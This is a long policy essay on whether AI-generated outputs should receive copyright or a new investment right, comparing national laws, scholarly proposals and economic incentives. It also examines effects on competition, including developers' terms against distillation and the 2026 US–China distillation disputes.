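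Most countries have no special protection for computer-generated works. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have rules similar to Britain's, but these are largely untested in court. The UK Government has described the legal position in the United States, the EU and China as of March 2026.

US copyright requires a human author who makes creative choices. The US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material, but applicants must disclose this material if there is more than a trivial amount, and describe what a person contributed. Copyright covers only that contribution. In February 2023, for example, the office limited its registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* to the text and the author's selection and arrangement of words and pictures. It excluded the individual pictures, which she had generated with the AI system Midjourney.

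The EU has no special rule for computer-generated works. Its copyright law requires creativity, so copyright is unlikely to cover wholly AI-generated text or images, though it can cover AI-assisted works. Related rights can still cover AI-generated recordings and films, and the database right can cover some collections of AI outputs.

China has no special provision, but its courts have been more willing to find a human author behind an AI-generated image. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, the claimant generated a picture with an AI tool and posted it online, and the defendant reposted it. The court found infringement because the claimant had determined some of the picture's details through his prompts. In another case, the claimant generated an image and edited it with other software. Two businesses used the image or an adaptation of it without permission, and the court ordered both to pay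 compensation.

These rulings do not create an investment-protection right. The first protected the picture because of the choices in the prompts, not the money spent on it, and a user who had spent more on computing but made no choices would have had a weaker claim. The rulings also narrow the category of works with no author. The same prompts may now produce a picture that belongs to its user in China but to nobody in the United States.

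The UK Government notes that the United States and China both have higher AI investment than Britain without a right like section 9(3), and suggests that incentives to develop AI may not depend on such protection. The comparison is weak evidence, since both countries have much larger economies. Section 9(3) was also unlikely to attract developers to Britain, because the person who types the prompt gets the same right whether the model comes from London or California. But the comparison does rule out the strong claim that AI investment needs a right in outputs.

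### What an unused right can show

Both rights arise automatically, so if section 9(3) works at all, a great many people in Britain own copyright in AI-generated pictures without knowing it. But a right can encourage investment only if people know about it and count on it before deciding to spend money. The British government asked in its consultation how people were using the protection and found minimal evidence that they were. This is stronger evidence of disuse than a lack of lawsuits, because a right can discourage copying without ever reaching court. Section 9(3) has therefore probably given people almost no incentive to invest in AI-generated material so far.

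A clearer right might still have an effect. Suppose a company could generate a collection of pictures for €1m. It expects to earn €0.8m without protection and €1.2m with a right that courts reliably enforce, so it would go ahead if the right were secure. If it thinks it has only a 25% chance of winning in court, its expected earnings fall to €0.9m and it drops the project. It would need at least a 50% chance to break even. The company needs protection, but the right doesn't lead it to invest because it doubts that a court would enforce it.

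Ukraine's experience makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Article 33 expressly covers objects that are not original, so it avoids the contradiction that makes section 9(3) so uncertain, and Shtefan still found no case. But the condition about lawful use may have made investors equally doubtful. The right has also existed for less than four years, all during a war that has affected Ukrainian businesses far more than any change in copyright law could, so this period is a poor test of the right.

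The British right is much older, but for most of its existence there were few wholly machine-made works anyone wanted to copy. Since generative AI spread, a firm with a lot of money at stake could have brought a test case or pressed the government to make the right secure. In the survey, 87% of those who answered a question about clarity thought the law would benefit from it, but most of the specific proposals aimed to help the creative industries, for instance by giving creators a share of the income from AI outputs. AI companies showed little interest. The simplest explanation is that most AI outputs cost so little to produce that their makers don't need a right in them. The consultation may have missed a few expensive exceptions.

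An unused right also provides no information about entrenchment. Neither country's right in computer-generated works has produced an example like the mapping dispute that 77M lost to Ordnance Survey, but a right can't exclude competitors if nobody enforces it. Britain's experience is therefore no evidence that a right in AI outputs would be harmless once firms began to rely on it.

Weak evidence for a right may not be enough to justify abolishing it, as Breyer thought of copyright, but abolishing section 9(3) is easier to justify because few people would lose anything they had relied on. That could change if the government waits. The provision does not yet have defenders like the publishers who called the database right crucial in 2005.

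## Proposals for a new right in AI outputs, and whether investment needs one

The British and Ukrainian rights last for decades and can cover outputs that cost almost nothing to make. Some legal scholars have proposed narrower rights that would last a few years or forbid only exact copying. They want to encourage investment in AI while leaving the public freer to use its outputs.

### What the proposals would protect

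*Robot Creativity* (Senftleben and Buijtelaar, 2020) considers a neighbouring right (also called a related right) for AI creations. It uses the theory that copyright exists to provide incentives to assess whether the law should protect these creations, and how far. It also weighs protection against the benefits of a larger public domain, and asks who is liable when an AI creation infringes someone else's rights. If lawmakers applied the incentive theory consistently, they would grant a firm a right only where the right brought about something that would not otherwise exist, however much the firm had spent.

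Sun (2022), in *Redesigning Copyright Protection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a right with these terms:

- **Object:** AI-generated works to which the system's developer contributed, if they show at least a little creativity and are not copies.
- **Holder:** the developer, who could transfer the right to users.
- **Term:** ten years from publication.
- **Forbidden acts:** verbatim copying.

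Under Sun's proposal, works that an AI system produced autonomously would stay in the public domain. Sun bases this division on a Chinese case. In August 2018 Tencent published a stock-market report written by its Dreamwriter system, and another company republished it the same day. A court in Shenzhen held that copyright protected the report. Dreamwriter had generated it in two minutes, but Tencent's staff had chosen the data, the templates and the conditions that triggered the writing.

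The developer of a general-purpose chatbot makes no such choices for a particular answer, so it is unclear whether Sun's right would cover most of what people generate today. Two parts of the proposal also conflict. Sun would give the holder control over adaptations, but a translation or remix is rarely a verbatim copy.

*Copyright in works created by artificial intelligence between creativity and investments* (Bonadio, McDonagh and Dinev, 2023) discusses a shorter right as a possible compromise between full copyright and none. It would cover machine-generated works, forbid only literal copying and last perhaps three years from publication, a term that Dutch delegates had suggested to an international association of intellectual property lawyers. The right would be meant to encourage people to develop and use creative AI, so either the developer or the user could hold it. The paper also cites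 Ramalho's 2017 proposal for a "disseminator's right", which would encourage people to make AI outputs public.

A short term need not weaken the incentive much. Suppose a picture's earnings halve every year, from €100 in the first year to €50 in the second and €25 in the third. It would earn seven-eighths of its lifetime total within three years. A ten-year term would add most of the remaining eighth but keep the picture out of the public domain for seven more years. A stock-market report like Tencent's loses most of its value within days, so its publisher needs far less than three years. A scientific dataset that takes years to find customers might need longer.

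Deciding who should hold the right is harder. Gabison, in *Who Holds the Right to Exclude for Machine Work Products?*, considers the machine, its creators, its owners and its operators, finds legal problems with all four, and argues that giving the right to any party distorts incentives. If the developer holds the right, a user who spends weeks choosing the best results owns none of them, but if users hold it, most of the rights go to people who spent a few cents.

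### The chip-layout right of 1984

Sun modelled the proposal on the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984. Manufacturers build computer chips in layers, using a set of stencils called masks, and the Act protects the layout of those layers. Designing a good layout took skill and money, but a competitor could copy it for a fraction of the cost. Most layouts were too obvious to patent, and copyright did not cover them because they were functional. Secrecy gave little protection either, since a competitor could lawfully buy a chip and take it apart.

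The chip industry lobbied heavily for protection, and Congress gave it a right in chip layouts that lasts ten years from registration or first commercial use, whichever comes first. The owner can stop others from reproducing the layout or distributing chips that contain it. Layouts that are commonplace in the industry do not qualify.

The right spread quickly. Congress offered to protect foreign firms' layouts if their countries protected American ones, which prompted other countries to pass similar laws. The European Community did so in 1986, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property now requires members to protect layouts. The EU made a similar offer with its database right but had much less success.

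American owners seem to have made little use of the right in its early years. Sun cites a 1990 article by Robert Risberg titled *Five Years Without Infringement Litigation Under the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act*. The Act may have deterred copying so well that nobody needed to sue. Risberg's subtitle, which refers to "diverse and incompatible process technologies", suggests another explanation. If each factory makes chips in its own way, a layout copied from one may be of little use in another, so copying is less of a threat with or without the Act.

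The lack of lawsuits does not show which explanation is right or whether the Act led to more chip designs. The precedent is still a warning about timing, because technology can remove the problem a right was meant to solve, and by then other countries may have adopted the right and a treaty may require them to keep it.

The chip industry also had a stronger case for a new right than AI companies do. A chip layout was expensive to design and cheap to copy, whereas most AI outputs are cheap to produce.

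### How easily a copier could avoid a narrow right

A ban on literal copying protects an AI output only if rewording it is difficult or makes it less valuable. AI systems have made rewording very cheap. Suppose a company has an AI system write a repair manual for heat pumps and pays engineers €50,000 to correct it. A competitor that is barred from copying the text can have another model reword it for a few euros and keep every correction. The right then barely raises the first company's expected earnings, so W stays close to N in the notation used for databases.

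Lawmakers could extend the right to reworded versions, but courts would have to tell copying from independent generation. Companies might also have to check every new output against those that others already owned. A narrow right is therefore less harmful largely because it protects less. Broadening it enough to protect the engineers' work would bring back many of the problems its supporters want to avoid.

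Protection against literal copying is more useful when people want one particular version. Listeners who like a hit song want that recording rather than a slightly different one. But record producers in the EU and Britain already have a related right in recordings, including AI-generated ones, so the new right would add most for popular still images.

Sun would require developers to label their works as AI-generated, to stop people from passing AI outputs off as human work. Developers who failed to do this would face a fine and have to apologize publicly. The duty to label would pass to users along with the right. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI outputs in a form that machines can detect, which could make Sun's rule easier to enforce if the marks survive editing.

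### The case against a new right

The US Copyright Office rejected extra protection for AI outputs in January 2025. The Library of Congress's *Inside the Copyright Office’s Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) reports that the Office received more than 10,000 comments in its AI inquiry, about half of them on whether copyright should cover AI outputs. The vast majority of commenters thought existing law was adequate. The Office agreed that nobody had made the case for changing it.

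According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Copyright Office pointed to incentives that developers already had, including intellectual property rights, funding and the advantage of being first to market. The law firm Reed Smith says the Office took the rapid development of AI systems as evidence that these incentives were sufficient. The Office also feared that protecting AI-generated content would discourage human authors and cause low-quality works to proliferate.

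In October 2020 the European Parliament also said that "technical creations generated by AI technology must be protected" by intellectual property law, though it doubted that copyright could cover works produced autonomously. Shtefan (2023) notes in *Creations of artificial intelligence* that Parliament did not settle what form the protection should take.

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026, by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). In it, the Parliament insists that fully AI-generated content which fails the test for copyright should remain outside copyright, and that "the public domain status of such outputs be clearly determined". The Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) gives one reason, warning that cheap AI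 content competes directly with creators and could reduce human cultural production.

The resolution is not binding, and it leaves open what should happen to the related rights that already cover AI-generated recordings and films. To put those outputs in the public domain, the EU would have to narrow the existing rights as well as refuse a new one. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) responds to the resolution's paragraphs on infringing outputs, deepfakes and labelling, but not to the one on the public domain.

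Bertin Martens (2024), an economist at the think tank Bruegel, goes further. In *Economic arguments in favour of reducing copyright protection for generative AI inputs and outputs*, he argues for weaker copyright protection for both the material used to train AI models and what the models produce.

Shtefan makes the most direct objection to the investment argument: investors have not asked for the right. After the invention of the printing press, publishers sought privileges to protect their spending. Record producers and broadcasters later argued that they needed protection, and obtained it in an international treaty in 1961. AI investors had started no comparable campaign. Bonadio and colleagues expected companies to begin lobbying soon, but OpenAI told the British government that losing the protection for computer-generated works would not affect the company.

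Bonadio and colleagues report the argument that refusing protection could eventually shrink the public domain, because a right would lead people to make more AI works, which would become free for everyone once protection ended. This can be true only of works that people would not make without the right, because any work they would have made anyway reaches the public domain sooner without it.

### One output, and the model behind it

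The incentive test is usually easy to apply to a single output. If a picture costs two cents to generate, a person has reason to generate it as long as it is worth at least two cents to them. Copying rarely reduces that value, because most users want the picture for their own purpose, such as a birthday card or a presentation, and lose nothing when someone else uses it too.

The cost can be much higher when someone has to generate many outputs to find a good one. If a company generates 10,000 pictures for €200 and pays someone €1,500 to choose the best 20, each chosen picture costs €85, and a copier can take just those 20. American copyright does not reward this effort. The U.S. Copyright Office says in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* that the time and expense of revising prompts are irrelevant, and that picking one output from several does not make someone its author. Copyright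 may cover the selection and arrangement of all 20, but a competitor could still take one. A new right could make a difference here if the company had no customers of its own and sold the pictures only through public websites.

Developing a model costs far more than generating an output with it, but the developer charges for access and gets its fee whether the user sells the output, gives it away or deletes it. A right in outputs would therefore help the developer only by making customers willing to pay more for access.

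Suppose customers generate a billion outputs a year and pay two cents for each, giving the developer €20m. Copying threatens 1% of the outputs, and a right would make each of those worth ten cents more to the customer. The customers gain €1m. If the developer can capture half of that through higher prices, its revenue rises to €20.5m. In general, the developer's gain is

Q × t × v × s,

where Q is the number of outputs, t the share that copying threatens, v the value of the right for each of those, and s the share of that value the developer captures. In this example the right would bring about only models that cost between €20m and €20.5m a year to provide. The gain would be larger for a specialised model whose customers mostly sold what they generated.

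The calculation leaves out the effects on other users and on later models. Some users would pay less for access if they had to worry about infringing rights in earlier outputs. In Yang and Zhang's economic model, stronger protection for AI outputs can slow AI development and make society worse off in the longer run.

Training data could produce such an effect. If the law makes generated pictures more profitable, some illustrators will generate pictures instead of drawing them, and developers will have less new human work to train on. The result therefore shows that protection meant to encourage AI could hold it back. The size of the effect depends on how much future models need new human work, and they will need less if they can improve by learning from AI-generated material that someone has checked.

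### Investment without a right in outputs

Investors have put billions of dollars into AI without a general right in its outputs. Funding for American AI companies rose from under $300m in 2011 to about $16.5bn in 2019, according to figures Shtefan cites. Spending has since grown far larger. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) gives planned capital spending for 2026 as about $220bn at Amazon, up to $205bn at Alphabet, about $170bn at Microsoft and up to $145bn at Meta. The total is up to about $740bn, though some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing and other business.

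These figures nearly refute the claim that nobody will invest in AI unless the law protects its outputs. The companies might have spent even more with such a right, but with spending already this high, supporters of one need to identify particular projects that its absence has prevented.

Such projects are more likely to involve outputs than models. The spending of Amazon and Microsoft is poor evidence about the prospects of a company that spends €2m on one dataset. Amazon and Microsoft can charge every customer who uses the data centres they build, but the smaller company may have to recover the whole sum from selling copies of the dataset.

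### Expensive outputs

Suppose a company has an AI model propose thousands of new materials and pays a laboratory €2m to test 500 of them, of which 40 work. A competitor that wants to manufacture the materials needs only the names of those 40. A right against literal copying would not stop it from using that information, so the right would do little to help the company recover what it spent on the test data, though patents on the materials might do more.

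The right would be more useful if customers wanted the complete results, for example to train their own models, because copying would then deprive the company of sales. In the EU, the cost of checking and organising the results may already qualify the dataset for the database right, while an American company would have to rely mainly on contracts and secrecy. Such datasets are probably the strongest case for a new right, but they are a small class of outputs. A grant could also pay for the tests without restricting who may use the results.

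Expensive films already have more protection. A production that costs €5m will probably involve people who write, select and edit, so ordinary copyright should cover their contributions. In the EU and Britain, the producer's related right also covers the film.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues argue that ownership makes it easier for creators to deal with the firms that develop their work. A studio might hesitate to film an AI-written script that a competitor could also film, though studios already film public-domain stories and can add human writing that copyright protects. The person who generated the script has a more serious problem, because a studio could read it and then use it without paying. A confidentiality agreement would help if the studio were willing to sign one.

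Verified code is software that someone has tested thoroughly or proved correct with a computer. Writing it with an AI system might cost €100, and verifying it might take €100,000 of computing and expert time. A copier benefits from that work because it can often rerun the tests or recheck the proof for much less than they cost to develop. It could also have a model rewrite the code and then run the same checks, so a ban on literal copying would again be easy to avoid. The company that paid for the verification can keep the code on its own servers and sell access, or charge for updates and support. Its position is weakest when customers need a copy of the code and have no reason to come back.

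Sun's proposal does not single out these expensive outputs, because it requires a little creativity but no minimum investment. A high spending threshold would fit the economic case better. Lawmakers would have to set it well above the €4,000 that was enough for the database right in Germany, and stop developers from counting a model's full cost towards each output. Otherwise, every output of a €1bn model could qualify, even if the model generates 100 billion outputs and so costs only one cent for each.

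## How a right in AI outputs would affect competition among AI firms

A right in AI outputs would concentrate the market most if it let leading developers stop others from training models on their models' outputs. Developers already forbid this in their contracts with users. But a contract binds only the people who accept it, and American courts may refuse to enforce this term even against them. A property right would bind everyone and would not depend on the contract being enforceable.

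### What developers' terms forbid

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual users, make the user the owner of the output as far as the law allows. The user may print an answer, sell it or post it online, but the terms forbid using it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's agreement with business customers contains the same ban, with some exceptions.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, collected similar terms from other developers. Some of those terms may have changed since.

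| Developer | Date of terms | What the user may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama 2) | July 2023 | Use outputs to "improve any other large language model" |
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Develop "products or services that compete with our Services" |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | July 2024 | Use its data to create or improve "any other AI service" |
| Google (Gemini) | February 2025 | "develop models that compete with the Services" |
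| Midjourney | February 2025 | Develop or offer "competitive products or services" |

The bans vary in breadth. Google's covers competing models, while Microsoft's covers any other AI service, so a hobbyist who trained a plant-identification app on Copilot's answers would break Microsoft's ban. Meta dropped its ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its new licence mainly required anyone who built a model from Llama to start the model's name with "Llama".

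### The distillation disputes

In distillation, engineers ask a strong model many questions, record the answers and train a second model to respond in the same way. Researchers often do this to make smaller models that cost less to run. A Stanford team, for example, built a small model called Alpaca from one of Meta's open models and answers from ChatGPT.

The main dispute is now between American and Chinese developers. In July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese competitors were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, and urged tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). By the end of that month the Trump administration was considering sanctions, according to *US Threatens Sanctions Over Alleged Chinese AI Model Distillation* (Curry, 2026).

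In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory in which they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, but say these campaigns broke the developers' terms and made it much quicker and cheaper to train a leading model. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against its Claude models to seven Chinese laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), these disclosures do not measure how much China's AI industry as a whole depends on distillation.

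*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models. In November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, by a student writer (Hansen, 2026), urged Congress to pass the pending Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Hansen also wanted the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

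Whether distillation breaks any law besides contract law is unsettled. *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft* (Ruwitch, 2026) treats the question as open, while *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (Reuters, 2026) describes the practice as legal and common in other parts of the world.

The American government's position is awkward. On 1 September the Justice Department backed OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. It argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use, which American law allows without permission, and that a duty to license everything would make training impossible. About a week later, the government issued its advisory against distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that the government cannot consistently hold both positions.

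Someone can consistently believe that anyone may learn from text on a public website and that nobody should get access to a paid service by breaking its terms. A property right in outputs would remove that distinction between public text and paid access, because it would also cover AI-generated text that anyone can read for free.

### Why the terms are hard to enforce

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley think the developers would have struggled to get either. Copyright mostly doesn't cover a model's outputs and may not cover its weights, the numbers it learns in training, so it is unclear what a developer is licensing when it attaches conditions to the outputs or weights.

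In the United States, federal copyright law overrides state law, including contract law, when the state law would protect much the same rights as copyright. Genius, a website that displays song lyrics it does not own, sued Google for copying the lyrics in breach of the site's terms. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because copyright law overrode it. In 2024 a judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which had collected and sold public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge thought X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system".

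Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing models to be especially vulnerable to this argument. The developer has told its users that they own the outputs, and it relies on fair use to train on other people's work while denying competitors the same freedom. Some American courts are more willing than others to enforce contracts that restrict material copyright doesn't protect, so the result may depend on where the developer sues. It may also differ in Europe, where the Ryanair ruling left the owner of an unprotected database free to restrict its use by contract.

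Laws against hacking offer AI developers little help. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not break the main federal statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Developers also have a practical reason not to sue. They collect huge amounts of material from websites whose terms may prohibit it, and a judgment that strengthened such terms could help others sue them.

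Even a fully enforceable contract binds only the people who agree to it. As Henderson and Lemley put it, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." Developers generally let users share outputs, and someone who finds those outputs on a public website has made no agreement with the developer. A right in AI outputs would give its owner a claim against that person, much as the database right gives database owners claims against people they have no contract with.

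### A developer, a user and a rival

Suppose a charity pays Apex, a leading AI developer, €10,000 to generate 200,000 worked solutions to maths problems, and posts them all on its free homework website. A start-up wants to use them to train an AI maths tutor that would compete with Apex's own. It expects to earn €400,000 from the tutor before paying for training data. Hiring people to write the solutions would cost €600,000, so the start-up will enter the market only if it can use the charity's solutions.

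Under contract alone, the start-up can go ahead. Apex's terms ban the charity from building a competing model, but the charity has only published the solutions, which the terms allow. The start-up never accepted the terms. Apex could close the charity's account, but the solutions would still be online.

Now suppose the law gives Apex a right in its model's outputs, with no exception for training. The start-up has to copy the solutions to train on them, so it needs a licence. If the start-up's tutor would cost Apex €700,000 in lost customers and lower prices, Apex will refuse, because the start-up cannot offer more than the €400,000 it expects to earn. Apex might still license the same solutions to a textbook publisher that doesn't compete with it. The right is therefore most likely to block the users who would bring prices down.

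If the charity holds the right instead, it has no market to defend and might accept €50,000. The start-up would enter and keep €350,000. But Apex would lose €700,000 from that deal, so it could afford to outbid the start-up for an exclusive licence. Apex might not have to pay anything, because its terms could require users to transfer their rights to Apex, or never to license them to its competitors.

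Giving the right to users can also block the start-up without anyone intending it. If the solutions were spread over 500 websites and each licence took €1,000 of staff and legal time to arrange, the start-up would spend €500,000 before paying any licence fees. It would drop the project, even though every owner might have been willing to sell.

The example assumes that the start-up can't generate good solutions itself. If another model could produce them for €10,000, and its terms allowed training, neither Apex nor the charity could keep the start-up out. The effect on competition therefore depends largely on how many good models are available and on what terms.

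### Contracts that return the right to developers

Most developers do not currently claim ownership of outputs. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. It found that 57 left any copyright in the outputs with the user and four gave it to the provider. But 54 also gave the provider a licence to use the outputs.

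These licences are non-exclusive, so the provider can use an output but cannot stop anyone else from using it. They would still help an established developer if the law created a new right in outputs. Of the 54 licences, 27 let the provider use outputs to serve other customers, 19 allow any business purpose and seven set no limit. A developer with millions of users could therefore have permission to train on a great many protected outputs, while a start-up would have to find and pay the owners of those outputs.

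The terms could also become less generous. A developer loses almost nothing by giving users the rights in an output while most outputs have no copyright. If the rights became valuable, developers would have more reason to keep them, and most of the terms let the provider change them at any time. The image generator Leonardo already claims the outputs of free users, while paying users own theirs.

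Competition for customers would limit this somewhat. A design agency would avoid a tool that took ownership of its logos, and this pressure may be why so many providers leave ownership with users. But people who use free versions have less bargaining power and seldom know what they have agreed to. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a site's terms.

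### Mass generation, similar outputs and training costs

A right that arises automatically also rewards anyone who generates material to claim rights in it. A company could generate 100 million short product descriptions for €10,000 if each cost a hundredth of a cent. Suppose software found similar wording on 50,000 small shops' websites, and the company demanded €200 from each. If only 2% paid, it would collect €200,000. Many shops with a good defence might pay anyway, because a lawyer would cost more. Large companies would receive such demands too, but they could spread the cost of a legal department over far more sales.

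Nothing of this kind seems to have happened under the British right in computer-generated works, though hardly anyone has tried to use it. The danger would be greatest with short, routine texts, which are the most likely to match by chance.

OpenAI warns users that others may receive similar output, and says its transfer of rights does not cover those other users' output. If two consultancies ask for a standard cancellation clause and receive nearly the same words, each may claim to own them. The best evidence of who was first would be in the developer's records. A small company that ran a model on its own computers and kept no records would find it harder to prove it was first than a customer of a large developer that logged every request.

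Users would bear much of the legal risk. Newman and Sawicki found that 75 of the 86 products they studied required users to cover the provider's costs from some legal claims. Only two promised, in certain circumstances, to protect the user if an output infringed someone's copyright. They left out several services whose customers rely on private agreements, and large firms that negotiate such agreements may get better protection than a small business that accepts the standard terms.

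The right would also make training data more expensive. In Arezzo's edited volume *Navigating the (Legal) Challenges of the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), Martin Senftleben argues that the EU's attempt to secure payment for human authors before developers train on their work is "likely to impede, if not thwart, AI innovation". A right in AI outputs would add another set of owners for developers to find and pay, and the fairness reasons for paying human authors would not apply to these owners.

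If a fifth of a training set of one billion web pages were AI-generated, licensing those 200 million pages at one cent each would cost €2m. That is 0.2% of a €1bn training budget but 40% of a €5m one. Finding the owners could cost more than the licences, since a web page rarely shows who generated it or with which model. Two large developers could also license each other's outputs in a single agreement, but a newcomer would have nothing to exchange.

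### How a right could help smaller firms

A right would also give small producers something to sell. If a two-person studio generates and sells game characters whose design involved no human creative choices, it has no copyright claim against a large publisher that copies one. With a right in each character, the studio could demand a fee or sell its catalogue to the publisher. An application maker that had generated and checked a specialist dataset could use its right in the data to attract investors.

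How much a studio gains from the right depends on whether a publisher needs its characters. If the publisher can generate similar ones for a few euros, it will do that instead of paying the studio. A small owner may also end up granting a dominant platform a free licence, as German news publishers did with Google. The right is therefore worth more to a small firm with an unusual, expensive dataset than to one with ordinary pictures.

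Leading developers might also publish more. A developer that posts a large set of its model's best answers for researchers also gives every competitor training data. With a right that covered training, it could publish the answers and still object if a competitor used them. Supporters of the data producer's right expected ownership of sensor data to have a similar effect, but the EU never tested the idea. A developer could also use the right against researchers whose findings it disliked, unless the law made an exception for research.

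Protection from distillation could also sustain spending on new models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes distillation in terms of the standard economic case for exclusive rights. Suppose a model costs €1bn to develop and would earn €1.4bn if competitors needed 18 months to match it. If distillation cut that to six months, the model might earn only €0.9bn, and the developer wouldn't build it. In that case, a right that stopped distillation would also help competitors, because without the right there would be no model for them to learn from.

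NSA, CISA and FBI support one step of this argument when they say that distillation saved the Chinese companies time and money. Evidence that it has discouraged spending is much weaker. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, and the largest American technology companies were still planning hundreds of billions of dollars of capital spending for 2026. But those companies also have income from advertising, shopping or cloud computing. A developer that sells only access to its model has less protection against cheap imitators. If distillation drove such developers out of business, it would itself increase concentration. Showing that this had happened would require figures on the sales they lost to distilled models.

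A right would also be of little use against the companies at the centre of the present dispute. Intellectual property rights apply country by country, so an American or European right in outputs would not ordinarily govern training in China. An owner could perhaps stop the sale of the finished model in Europe, if the law treated the model as an infringing product. The same owner could sue a start-up in Lyon over the training itself. Sanctions and trade restrictions at least let a government choose its targets, whereas owners could enforce a property right against any domestic competitor.

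### Computing power, capital and customers

Leading developers' market power comes mainly from sources other than rights in AI outputs. A few companies dominate the supply of AI chips and cloud computing, and training a leading model takes more capital than most firms can raise. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a doctoral thesis on copyright and machine learning, White (2025) also considers data, economies of scale and network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Distribution matters too, because a company with a popular search engine can offer its chatbot to that search engine's users at little extra cost.

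Control of individual outputs may matter less than control of what a developer learns from its users. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes more from learning that accumulates through training and feedback than from any single output. For example, if users keep correcting the same mistake in a model's tax advice, the developer can train the next version to avoid it. A rival that copied every published answer would still lack those corrections. The developer can use them under its contracts with users, whether or not it has a right in the answers.

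The market for models appears more open than the market for chips. The September advisory mentions four American model families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok) as targets and six Chinese companies as distillers. That makes at least ten developers whose models are important enough to draw government attention, though one or two of them could still have most of the customers.

Open-weight models make it easier to enter the market because other companies can download the published weights and run the models themselves. Fedasiuk reports that the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, set off a new round of American policy debate in July 2026. If the licence allowed it, the start-up in the earlier example could use such a model to generate its own maths solutions without dealing with Apex or the charity.

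A broad right in outputs could threaten this alternative. The American agencies accuse Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, among others, of distillation. If the right covered models trained on protected outputs without permission, Apex could sue a European company for offering an open-weight model, even if that company did not help train it. The start-up might then avoid the model for fear of a lawsuit.

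A right in AI outputs could also raise prices. Martindale describes American companies' concern that distillation produces cheaper alternatives overseas. Those alternatives reduce the companies' income, but they also lower prices for customers. If a right slowed the arrival of cheaper models, customers would pay more for every kind of AI output, including those nobody would want to copy.

The other sources of market power also make the right more harmful than it would be alone. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, which it links to China's need to offset American limits on chip sales. Outputs can evidently replace some of the computing power a developer lacks. A European start-up that can't afford enough chips is in a similar position. If it also lost the use of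 AI outputs found online, the established firms' advantage in chips would matter more.

A right in outputs would therefore be unlikely to create a dominant developer, but it could help one stay dominant by closing off distillation, a cheap way for competitors to catch up. The effect would be large only if distillation were important to new competitors and they had no good open-weight model to learn from. The disclosures of 2026 make it plausible that distillation is important to them, but don't show how important, and they currently do have good open-weight models to learn from.

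### Choices that would change the result

Giving the right to the developer is the most dangerous choice for competition, because all of a model's outputs would belong to one owner that competes with the people who want to train on them. Giving it to users helps only if developers cannot use their contract terms to take it back. Lawmakers could void any term that transfers the right to the developer. Newman and Sawicki, who recommend voiding some one-sided AI terms for other reasons, warn that companies may keep using void terms because they still deter people, and suggest that lawmakers also consider penalties.

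Keeping the term short would help competing developers less than artists. A picture that becomes free to use after three years is still useful to someone who wants to adapt it. Answers from a model that was the best three years ago are much less useful for training, because better models, some of them free, will have replaced it. A three-year right could therefore cover nearly the whole period in which a rival would want the outputs.

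A right that covered only literal copying would not help the rival either, because a developer normally copies text exactly when adding it to a training set. Even the narrow rights that some scholars have proposed could block distillation unless they included an exception for training.

An exception for training would affect competition more than any other choice. Lemley and Casey (2021), in *Fair Learning*, argue that machine-learning systems should generally be free to train on databases, whether or not copyright covers the contents. They expect broad access to make AI systems better, safer and fairer. White also sees copyright law as a possible way to increase competition in AI markets. Under the exception, the start-up could train on the charity's solutions no matter who owned them, and the owner could still stop a publisher from reprinting them.

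An exception meant to protect competition would have to apply even if the owner objected or a contract forbade the use. If owners could opt out, as they can from the EU's general exception for text and data mining, Apex would presumably do so for every output it owned. Senftleben points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to respect copyright owners' opt-outs even when they train their models outside Europe. If lawmakers extended that rule to AI outputs, a developer anywhere in the world could lose access to the European market for ignoring Apex's opt-out.

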